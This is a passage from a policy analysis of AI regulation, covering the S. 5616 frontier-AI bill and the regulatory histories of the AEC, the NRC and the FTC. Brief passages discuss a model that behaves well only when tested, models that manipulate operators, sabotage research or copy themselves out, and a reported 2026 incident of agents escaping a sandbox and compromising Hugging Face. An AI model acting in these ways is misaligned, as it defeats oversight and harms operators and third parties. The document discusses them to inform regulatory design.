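- compulsory audits by the oversight body or another outside organisation

The Institute supported its argument about the threshold with an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a developer could then match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations and would not need a licence.

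The best reason to leave autonomy off the list is that nobody knew how to test for it well, as the Institute admitted. Evaluators test for misuse by asking experts which actions would be most dangerous and then checking whether the model can help a person carry them out, but to test for autonomy they would have to discover everything the model can do. A body that must grant or refuse a licence needs a firmer test than that. But the Institute pointed out that misuse tests have a similar problem, since no one could be sure of having drawn out a model's full abilities in biology either, and the sponsors had been willing to license on those tests. The sponsors could also have required developers to look for autonomy risks and report what they found, without making the licence depend on it.

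### S. 5616, clause by clause

Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 19 December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce under a new Under Secretary. Commerce was one of four possible homes the sponsors had considered. They kept part of another option, an interagency committee, by requiring the Office to coordinate with eight named agencies, each of which would lend it at least one employee.

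| Part of the mandate | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, with radiological added |
| Coverage trigger | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or intended for a listed field | The same, and accessible to users in the United States |
| Moment | Notice before training, licence before release | Safeguards and security during development, test and review before release |
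| Powers | Tiered licences | Power to prohibit a release, fines, prison terms |
| Change | Regular re-evaluation, with reports on new risks | Recommendations and studies sent to Congress |

Read literally, the requirement that a model be accessible to American users would exclude unreleased models, which the Office was meant to review. A court would probably follow the bill's evident purpose and include them, since the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone taking steps towards training a covered model. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to a model that a company kept for its own staff.

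Two clauses limit the Under Secretary's testing powers to the listed threats. The Under Secretary would write standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but the standards could "only address" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Under Secretary would also design an evaluation for developers to run before release, but "may not require" its use to test for anything else. Most mandates withhold power over unlisted matters simply by not mentioning them. Here the drafters added an explicit prohibition, so no future Under Secretary could argue that the job implicitly included testing for deception or self-copying.

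**Baseline risk.** The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to a danger. The Under Secretary would first measure a person's ability to create a listed threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Suppose that 2 out of 100 volunteers can work out how to make a certain toxin from books, search engines and small AI models, and 12 can do it with the new model as well. The baseline is 2 percent and the model adds ten percentage points. The baseline excludes every covered model, including those of competitors, so a developer could not defend its model by arguing that a rival's gives the same help. The baseline does include models below the threshold, so as they improved, it would rise and a new frontier model would appear to add less.

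Under the plan, the Under Secretary would decide how much added risk was too much and write standard rubrics for judging whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. The Office would have had wide discretion within a narrow subject.

The sponsors' press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test". The developer runs it and submits the results. The Under Secretary may then begin a review and demand further materials, and must finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. This falls short of the outside audits that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had wanted, because the developer still produces the evidence.

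If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security, the Under Secretary may forbid the model's release. The developer must receive an explanation, can ask for a second review within another 90 days, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. This power replaced the April licence, under which a model would have stayed off the market if the office did nothing. Under S. 5616, the developer could release the model in that case. The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" in their press release, and although the bill does not contain that phrase, the procedure would have worked in much that way.

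The procedure has two gaps. The bill doesn't expressly stop a developer from releasing a model while a review is under way, although the Secretary could have written timing rules to prevent it. It also doesn't give the Office a clear power to recall a model after release, since a prohibition must follow a review and a review starts with a developer's notice that it wants to release a model.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and the Under Secretary could fine anyone who broke its other requirements up to $1,000,000 a day. The bill authorised $50 million for the Office, which Congress would still have had to appropriate, and allowed the Office to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules.

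The plan would require owners to report any data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a site could train a model using 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A site a quarter of that size could train the same model in about 46 days, and its owner would not have to report it.

### The power to study and the power to act

One of the Office's four purposes is not limited to listed threats. The Under Secretary would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence" and report to Congress within three years of enactment, then at least every two years.

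Under the bill, such a report would not trigger any action. The Office could not add a hazard to the list, impose a temporary hold, or require developers to test for what it had found unless Congress passed another law. Congress would also have to pass a law to change the computing threshold, on which the Secretary of Commerce would send recommendations at least every two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the threshold might already be eight times too high by the time the first recommendation was due.

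The Office would also have had little means of studying unforeseen risks, because it could demand materials only for reviews, and reviews cover only the listed threats. For anything else it would depend on published research, what companies chose to tell it, and what its staff happened to notice during reviews. Suppose that, during a biological review, staff notice that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. An assertive Under Secretary might argue that this makes the developer's results on pathogens worthless, and prohibit the release on biological grounds. But if other evidence showed that the biological results were sound, the Office could only describe the behaviour in its next report.

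Drafting a law this way is defensible because each extension of the government's power over an industry gets its own vote, as Lankford would have wanted, and the studies give legislators evidence to vote on. But the scheme relies on Congress to act promptly. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that when Romney was asked in June whether his proposal would pass that year, he thought it unlikely, "because we move as slow as molasses". Alstott had asked for a government function that could identify a new kind of threat and respond to it faster than before, but the senators adopted only the part about identifying it.

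### Whether the bill covered misalignment

Some supporters described the bill as broader than it was. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as a safeguard against "the misuse and misalignment of powerful frontier AI models" in a statement by MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the claim, if right, would answer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's main criticism.

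The bill does not use the word "misalignment". Its closest reference is in the definition of red-teaming, which includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But the definition ties those behaviours to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the clause on standards has the same limit.

MacKenzie's description still has some basis. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model that posed cyber risks to national security, and the bill doesn't say the attacker must be human. A model with a demonstrated tendency to break into other computers on its own would arguably qualify. But the rest of the process is designed around a person using the model. Baseline risk measures what "a person" can do without the model, which has no obvious meaning when the model acts alone, and the review covers whether a developer has sufficiently guarded against dangerous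 outputs. A model that manipulated its operators or sabotaged research without involving a weapon or a network would fall outside the listed threats.

The definition of deployment matters more, because it covers only giving someone access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". The Office could have set red-teaming standards for cyber risks during development, but it would have had no release to prohibit while a company tested a model or used it in-house. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a failure under these conditions in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

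The provision that came closest to addressing loss of control was not limited to listed threats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, would have set standards for safeguarding the weights of frontier models, regardless of who or what might remove them. These standards would probably have made it harder for a model to copy itself to outside systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made the same point about security measures in general, though it wanted rules written specifically to prevent such copying.

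The Center for AI Policy, which in 2023 had asked Blumenthal and Hawley for tests of self-replication and deception, described S. 5616 more accurately. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, praised the bill only for guarding against misuse in weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks.

### The end of the bill

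Green-Lowe also acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after the senators introduced the bill, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, an entry in the legislation tracker of the science policy news service FYI, lists the introduction as the only action. The broad plans also failed in that Congress, as the Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became a bill and Warren and Graham's proposal for a commission for online platforms lapsed. Lenhart's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) catalogues both.

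The two weeks in December were too short to show whether Congress prefers a short list, but the changes made over the previous eight months are more informative. Between April and December the sponsors dropped the proposed licence but did not shorten the list of hazards. Moran credited feedback from the technology industry, among others, for the final version. These choices are consistent with the objections on record. According to Roll Call, IBM opposed licensing and any federal oversight of advanced models, and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. Limiting the regulator to weapons would do little to address that objection.

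Limiting the bill to listed threats may still have helped attract sponsors. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored it even though it included prison terms, but Warren and Graham had also crossed party lines to back a much broader mandate. The idea of letting the government refuse approval has since lost ground. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that gives the government 30 days' access to certain models before release and expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Akin's bulletin *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

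## The Atomic Energy Commission, its control of a whole technology and its 1974 breakup

Congress has not yet let any AI body refuse to approve a model, but it once gave a single agency control over all nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, developed its reactors and licensed private power plants until Congress broke it up in 1974. The licensing work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Senator Graham compared to an AI regulator in 2023.

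The AEC lost the public's trust over safety. Its mandate was very wide, but it also had a duty to promote the technology it regulated, and it answered mainly to one congressional committee that wanted the technology to succeed. An AI law could copy any of these features without the others, so it matters which of them caused the loss of trust.

### From government monopoly to licensed industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member commission and gave the federal government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. Companies could not use it commercially, and secrecy rules kept most technical information from them. Congress was mainly concerned with weapons and mentioned peaceful uses only in passing.

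By 1954 the Cold War had reversed this policy. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), officials feared that Britain and especially the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private firms and directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in developing it. The AEC also had to write rules to protect the public from radiation, and it kept its weapons programme. Walker and Wellock judge that these three jobs were hard to separate but incompatible within one agency. They also credit the AEC with careful work on safety, although they wrote as historians for the NRC, which replaced it. Their account condenses longer books, including *Controlling the Atom* (1984), by George Mazuzan and Walker, and Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992).

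Congress supervised the programme through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 Act had created with nine senators and nine representatives. In 1953 Time magazine called the committee "an effective board of directors" for atomic energy. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee wanted reactors quickly, and in 1956 two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed a bill for the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the threat of another one pressured the AEC to show that private industry was making progress.

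A company needed two approvals from the AEC to build and run a reactor. The AEC granted a construction permit if it accepted the company's safety analysis, and then an operating licence once it found that the finished plant met its requirements. Officials judged each application separately because reactor designs were too new and varied for uniform standards. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed each application.

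### The materials outside the law

The AEC's control had gaps even within its own field, because the 1954 Act covered only defined classes of material. Source material meant uranium and thorium, and special nuclear material meant plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction. By-product material meant anything made radioactive by producing or using special nuclear material. Natural radium fell outside all three classes because it forms in the ground as uranium decays.

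Radium was known to be dangerous. Before the Second World War, people had used it for what Walker and Wellock call "frivolous purposes", with tragic results for those who received large doses. Yet under the 1954 Act a hospital needed a federal licence for radioactive cobalt from a reactor but not for a radium source that did a similar job. States decided whether to regulate radium.

The Act did let the Commission add materials to the first two classes, with the President's written consent, but only if they could release large amounts of atomic energy or were essential to producing a material that could. Those tests suited bombs and reactor fuel, but a substance that was dangerous only because it was radioactive could not pass them, however much harm it did.

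Congress extended the NRC's authority to radium in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, fifty-one years after the 1954 Act and at a time when officials were worried about dirty bombs. The 2005 Act covers radium sources intended for commercial, medical or research use, along with materials made radioactive in particle accelerators. It also lets the NRC cover other concentrated natural sources that pose a threat similar to radium's. Romney's first list of AI threats had a closely related gap.

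### How promotion affected decisions on safety

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there "without public hazard", and doubted that the company could settle the matter on schedule.

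The public learned of these doubts because two commissioners spoke too freely at budget hearings. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was eager to show that industry was making progress and told a House committee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not finished reviewing the application. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was arguing for more research money, disclosed the advisory committee's conclusions. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if the members kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

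The AEC issued the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. It added the word "conditional", meaning that the company would have to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The two-stage procedure gave him a respectable argument, because nobody would load fuel until the AEC had reviewed the reactor again. But the company had spent $8 million before it received the permit, and by the time of the second review it would have a nearly finished plant, so refusing a licence would be much harder than refusing a permit.

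Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, asked his staff whether Congress should give promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed smaller reforms, which would write the advisory committee into law, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three, but he attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted. Congress passed the bill in August 1957 as the Price–Anderson Act, under which the government would cover up to $500 million of damage from a reactor accident beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered.

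Walker and Wellock think that the AEC regarded growth as more urgent than safety, but not as more important. Safety questions were matters of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that somebody would answer them later than to assume that companies would build reactors.

### Thermal pollution and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

The AEC regulated only the radiation hazard of nuclear power. Power plants also draw large amounts of water from rivers or lakes to condense steam, and return the water 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. This can kill fish and encourage plants that spoil the water. Coal plants also discharge warm water, but nuclear plants used steam less efficiently and gave off more waste heat. In the late 1960s members of Congress, state agencies and journalists urged the AEC to make its licensees deal with the problem.

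The AEC answered that the 1954 Act gave it authority over radiation only, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed. But it opposed bills to extend that authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that compulsory cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. Like the Environmental Protection Agency when it later refused to regulate greenhouse gases, the AEC was resisting a wider role, which is the opposite of mission creep. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most fossil-fuel plants too, and by then many utilities had decided that cooling towers cost less than lawsuits and delay.

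The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, widened the AEC's duties by requiring every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its activities. The AEC responded grudgingly, proposing to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to let its licensing boards consider environmental issues only if a party raised them, and to wait until March 1971 to start. It thought nuclear plants were better for the environment than coal plants, and its staff were already overloaded. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent. The average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than eighteen months.

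Environmentalists sued over a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the AEC in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The court wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act", and ordered the agency to revise its rules in four respects. Environmental protection was now part of the AEC's mandate, and it could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for somebody to object.

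The ruling that the AEC could not rely on other agencies' assessments is the most useful one for designers of an AI body that would share its field with other regulators. When a state certifies that a plant's warm water meets its temperature limit, it has checked one standard, but not whether the electricity is worth the remaining harm to the bay or whether a different cooling system would reduce that harm. Only the AEC could weigh the whole project, so it had to do so itself.

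James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided with his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". The AEC could have changed its attitude earlier without an amendment to its statute, but it took a court ruling and a new chairman.

### The emergency cooling hearings of 1972–73

The AEC had meanwhile lost confidence in an assumption that engineers had long relied on, that the containment building around a reactor would keep radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the core can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Companies had rapidly scaled up their designs from 200 megawatts or less to about 1,000 megawatts without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 a task force that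 the AEC had set up at the advisory committee's urging reported that a melted core might break through the building. The public's protection would then depend on an emergency system that floods the core with water, and engineers had little experimental evidence that it worked.

The AEC planned a test reactor to find out. The project ran late, partly because of weak management, and the AEC took money from it and from other research on existing reactors to fund the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. They let the coolant escape through a break and then injected emergency water, but steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the water left through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in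 many ways, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the result surprised the researchers, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident.

The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It kept the results from the public and even withheld information about them from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC published interim requirements for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The requirements in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

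The secrecy made things worse when the news came out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the requirements vague and meaningless, and critics demanded that the AEC shut down the eleven plants then operating. Scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of the group's doubts, though they did not express them in the same terms. The AEC agreed to a public hearing, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once instead of in each licensing case.

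The hearing took 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It made public disagreements among the AEC's experts that had mostly stayed inside the agency, and newspapers put some of the testimony on their front pages. The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973, with revisions that Walker and Wellock call small but important.

In 1956 and again in 1971, specialists working for the AEC raised a serious doubt, and the commissioners treated it mainly as a potential embarrassment to the programme. The later episode went further because outsiders could now question the agency's experts at a public hearing. This change is central to Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991), a history of expertise in the nuclear programme. He argues that disputes among specialists had long stayed within the government, and that nuclear power lost support as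 those disputes moved into public forums. On his view, the AEC's troubles came both from bad decisions and from promoting the technology on the authority of experts who disagreed.

### The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974

By then, critics' main argument against the AEC was that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the energy crisis prompted Congress to act. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted one agency to develop all sources of energy and another to concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster. His bill would have moved the AEC's research elsewhere, renamed the rest the Nuclear Energy Commission, and left its regulatory division unchanged.

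Senators thought a new name would not be enough. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), describes the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on civilian reactor development and regulation, or 3.8 percent. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14 percent. The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees. Development took up so much of the commissioners' time that they left the daily work of regulation to a single director.

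The committee also found that the regulatory division's focus on reactor safety had drawn attention away from the theft of nuclear material. An internal AEC study had concluded that the measures to stop thieves from taking bomb-grade material from private companies were "entirely inadequate", partly because they got less attention than reactors. The senators kept this work in the new commission rather than giving it to a separate agency with a narrow mandate, and they created three offices of equal rank, for reactor safety, for the security of nuclear materials and for safety research. Under Nixon's bill, the regulator would have depended on the development agency or outside contractors for its research. The committee gave it its own research staff, because a regulator that relied on the developers for evidence would not be fully independent of them.

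President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975, as did the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's weapons work and research (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. Congress also abolished the Joint Committee that year and divided its work among several committees in each chamber.

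### Three Mile Island and the safety-only regulator

The NRC's only job was to regulate nuclear power and materials, so its early record shows what happened when the regulator kept a wide mandate but no longer promoted the technology. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Engineers had relied on backup systems, but a single fire could damage several of them at once.

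Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators did not recognise it. The emergency cooling system, the subject of the long hearings, started as designed, but the operators then cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. Less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

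The AEC and then the NRC had prepared mainly for a large pipe break, which they considered the most likely way to lose coolant. They had given much less attention to small faults and confused operators. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC had the legal authority to do this, and it had no duty to promote nuclear power that might have held it back.

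The NRC's broad mandate helped it respond to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another for full power until August 1980. It tightened the training and licensing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site, studied small failures that could grow into large ones, and opened an office to analyse reports from working plants. Under a statute that listed only large pipe breaks, it would have had to ask Congress for authority to do much of this. But the NRC could not force state governments to cooperate. It required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, and New York and Massachusetts refused to take part in order to keep two plants from opening. One of them, Shoreham on Long Island, never went into commercial operation.

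### Which feature failed

The breadth of the AEC's subject explains the least about its failure. Congress left that breadth almost unchanged in 1974, yet the NRC responded to Three Mile Island more openly than the AEC had to its own surprises. Breadth did some harm by crowding some hazards out of the agency's attention, as the neglect of bomb-grade material shows, and even the NRC focused on the accidents it expected. A shorter list of threats would not have fixed this, because someone writing one in 1970 would probably have put the large pipe break first and left out the kind of stuck valve involved at Three Mile Island.

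The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power explains its most damaging choices. It led the AEC to permit the breeder reactor near Detroit, divert research money, oppose powers to regulate waste heat, and stay silent about the Idaho tests. In each case, protecting the growth of nuclear power did some harm to safety, the environment or public knowledge. But in June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permissible radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100 despite industry protests, though partly to disarm its critics. Its failures were also worst where the science was least settled. A regulator responsible only for safety would have faced the same ignorance, but would have had less reason to hide it.

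This was an odd kind of regulatory capture, because in the 1950s the AEC was courting the industry. Utilities expected high costs and little quick profit, so the AEC offered them research in its laboratories, waived charges for the use of nuclear fuel for seven years, and supported the insurance law. Its bias came from its own statute, which instructed it to help the industry grow, so conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would not have corrected it. The remedy for that is to separate promotion from regulation. The two senators' 2025 bill would instead combine AI testing with development by placing it in the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's development work and now develops AI for scientific research.

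Having a single overseer made matters worse, though the committee did sometimes challenge the AEC. It was furious about the Detroit permit and forced the AEC to open its licensing to public view. But its members disagreed with the AEC mainly about how to build reactors faster, and in 1971 they were still pressing it to speed up licensing. They also depended on the AEC for information, and it twice withheld information from them. People worried about safety had few other places to turn within the system. Minnesota limited one plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed, but a federal appeals court struck down the limit in 1971 because federal law pre-empted it. Most of the pressure that changed the AEC's behaviour came from a court, the press, outside scientists and citizens at hearings.

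These causes cannot be completely separated, because Congress ended the promotional duty and the Joint Committee within three years of each other, while public distrust of government was growing. But the committee still existed during the NRC's first two years, and the NRC did not behave like the AEC in that time. This is modest evidence that the promotional duty mattered more than the committee.

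### The complaint that safety stifles the industry

A regulator responsible only for safety may be too cautious. Officials get the blame for an accident, so they have reason to ask for another study. If a new reactor would replace a coal plant, the delay also causes deaths from air pollution, which do not appear in the regulator's record. This is the best argument against the 1974 breakup, and it applies equally to an AI licensing body that could delay a useful medical model.

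The industry's history supports the complaint only in part. In 1974 the Senate committee cited projections that 1,000 reactors would produce 60 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual figures were about 100 reactors and 20 percent. But utilities had also complained of delay under the AEC, and one executive called its licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". New orders ended in 1978, before Three Mile Island. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had construction permits from the mid-1970s. Costs, accidents and local opposition would have hurt the industry under any regulator, and it is hard to say how much the NRC added to the harm.

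Congress has pressed the NRC about this for decades. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the agency, including what they call its "near-death experience" in the 1990s. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the NRC, threatened a deep budget cut unless it changed how it regulated. Although the Joint Committee no longer existed, a single senator with control over the agency's funding could still put strong pressure on it.

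In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement to say that its licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. The Act also lowers fees for companies that apply to build advanced reactors. It makes the benefits of nuclear power part of how the agency describes its purpose, though it does not require the NRC to promote the industry. Energy Central's *NRC at 50* reported that "efficiency" was on everyone's mind at the agency's fiftieth anniversary celebration that October.

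President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which sets a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. In it, he blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks without considering the harm its caution does. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. It is also to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, which has shaped radiation limits since the 1940s. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the research group that published the study by Longstreth and colleagues, says the overhaul aims for speed, efficiency and consistency, and calls for more targeted reforms.

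The deadlines answer a fair complaint, because they can discipline a slow agency without telling it what to decide. A national target for new capacity is closer to the instruction of 1954, and a commissioner whom the President can fire at will will find it harder to ignore. The formal separation remains, since the Energy Department keeps development and the NRC's governing statutes still make it responsible for safety. The order also tells the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The AEC kept this committee's warning secret in 1956. The order cannot abolish the committee, because Senator Anderson's amendments of 1957 made it a statutory body.

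## The Federal Trade Commission and a ban on unfair practices with no list

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition" and left five commissioners to decide case by case what those were. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, defined the materials it covered so narrowly that radium stayed outside federal control for half a century. The FTC still enforces the 1914 ban, along with a later one on unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. In 2026 it opened an investigation of AI laboratories. Its history offers more than a century of evidence on how an agency uses a mandate without a list, and on who restrains it.

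### Why Congress refused to write a list

The drafters of the 1914 Act considered listing unfair practices and rejected the idea. The Senate committee reasoned that there were too many to define, and that if it wrote twenty of them into law, businesses could invent others. Negotiators from the two chambers wrote in the conference report that human inventiveness in this field has no limit, so legislators who banned every known practice would have to start again at once. Justice Byron White relied on both documents in the Supreme Court's *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972), and noted that Congress had also declined to tie the word "unfair" to any existing legal standard.

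In 1914 Congress also passed the Clayton Act, which listed specific practices to restrict, such as price discrimination and some mergers. Its merger clause covered a company that bought a competitor's shares but not one that bought its factories. Companies bought factories instead, and Congress did not close the gap until 1950. The FTC Act let the commission call almost any business practice unfair, but this did little to close the gap before then, because the Supreme Court held in 1927 that the commission could not use the act to make Eastman Kodak sell laboratories it had bought.

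The commission could order a company to stop, but it could not fine the company for a first offence, and in most cases it still can't unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. A business that misjudged the meaning of "unfair" would usually receive an order before it faced a penalty. This makes a vague prohibition much easier to defend than one in a law like S. 5616, under which executives could have gone to prison.

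### From competitors to consumers

Courts at first read the open clause narrowly. In 1931 the Supreme Court blocked an order against the misleading advertising of an obesity remedy because the commission had not shown harm to the seller's competitors, and harm to customers was not enough. Three years later the Court let the commission stop a company from selling sweets through a kind of lottery, which exploited children. Congress settled the question in 1938 with the Wheeler–Lea amendment, which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban. The House committee explained that the law would now treat the consumer as "of equal concern" with the honest merchant. Elected legislators thus made the largest expansion of the commission's mandate.

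The 1972 case concerned Sperry & Hutchinson, which sold trading stamps to supermarkets and petrol stations to give to shoppers as a bonus. Shoppers exchanged books of 1,200 stamps for goods at one of 850 centres. Independent traders set up exchanges where collectors could swap or buy stamps, and the company suppressed these exchanges. When the commission ordered it to stop, the company argued that the FTC could act only against practices that broke antitrust law, deceived people or offended public morals.

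The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that the commission could consider public values beyond those in antitrust law. But it did not uphold the order, because the commission had reasoned only about competition in its written decision, and its lawyers then defended the order in court as a protection for consumers. The justices held that an agency must state its grounds when it acts and that its lawyers cannot supply better ones afterwards.

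### Children's advertising and the Act of 1980

The commission interpreted its authority broadly. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and its staff also wanted to ban all advertising aimed at children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell them something. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Critics of the commission still use the phrase, as in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

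Congress let the commission's funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency on 1 May 1980, and passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act later that month. The Act suspended the commission's power to base any advertising rule on unfairness. It also barred the commission from using unfairness as the basis for the children's advertising rule, and that ban remains law. The commission could no longer study the insurance business unless a congressional committee asked it to. The two chambers also gave themselves a veto over the commission's rules, which they used in 1982 to cancel a rule on used-car dealers. The Supreme Court ended such vetoes in 1983.

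The evidence is mixed on whether the 1978 proposal was mission creep, though opponents of broad mandates treat it as a standard example. The commission had been protecting children from sellers since the 1930s, and in 1975 Congress had confirmed its power to write rules for whole industries, but the scale of the intervention was new. The commission abandoned the proposal in 1981, so no advertiser had to obey it. The commission seems to have misjudged how far it could go politically, and the statute was too vague to serve as a warning.

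The episode also partly answers the complaint that vague mandates are unaccountable, since Congress held back the agency's budget and changed the law within about two years. But the loudest complaints came from advertisers, insurers and other organised industries that could afford to lobby, while parents worried about their children's teeth had no comparable influence. Congress can correct an agency after the event, but the groups best able to get its attention are likely to obtain most of the corrections.

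### The three-part test

In December 1980, with Congress still watching closely, the commission set out in a letter to two senators how it would decide what was unfair. Congress wrote the substance of this test into law in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets all three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
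3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The commission may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. Before 1980 it also asked whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous, which left far more to the commissioners' own values. The children's advertising plan would have had trouble meeting the second condition, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, because parents could choose not to buy the cereal.

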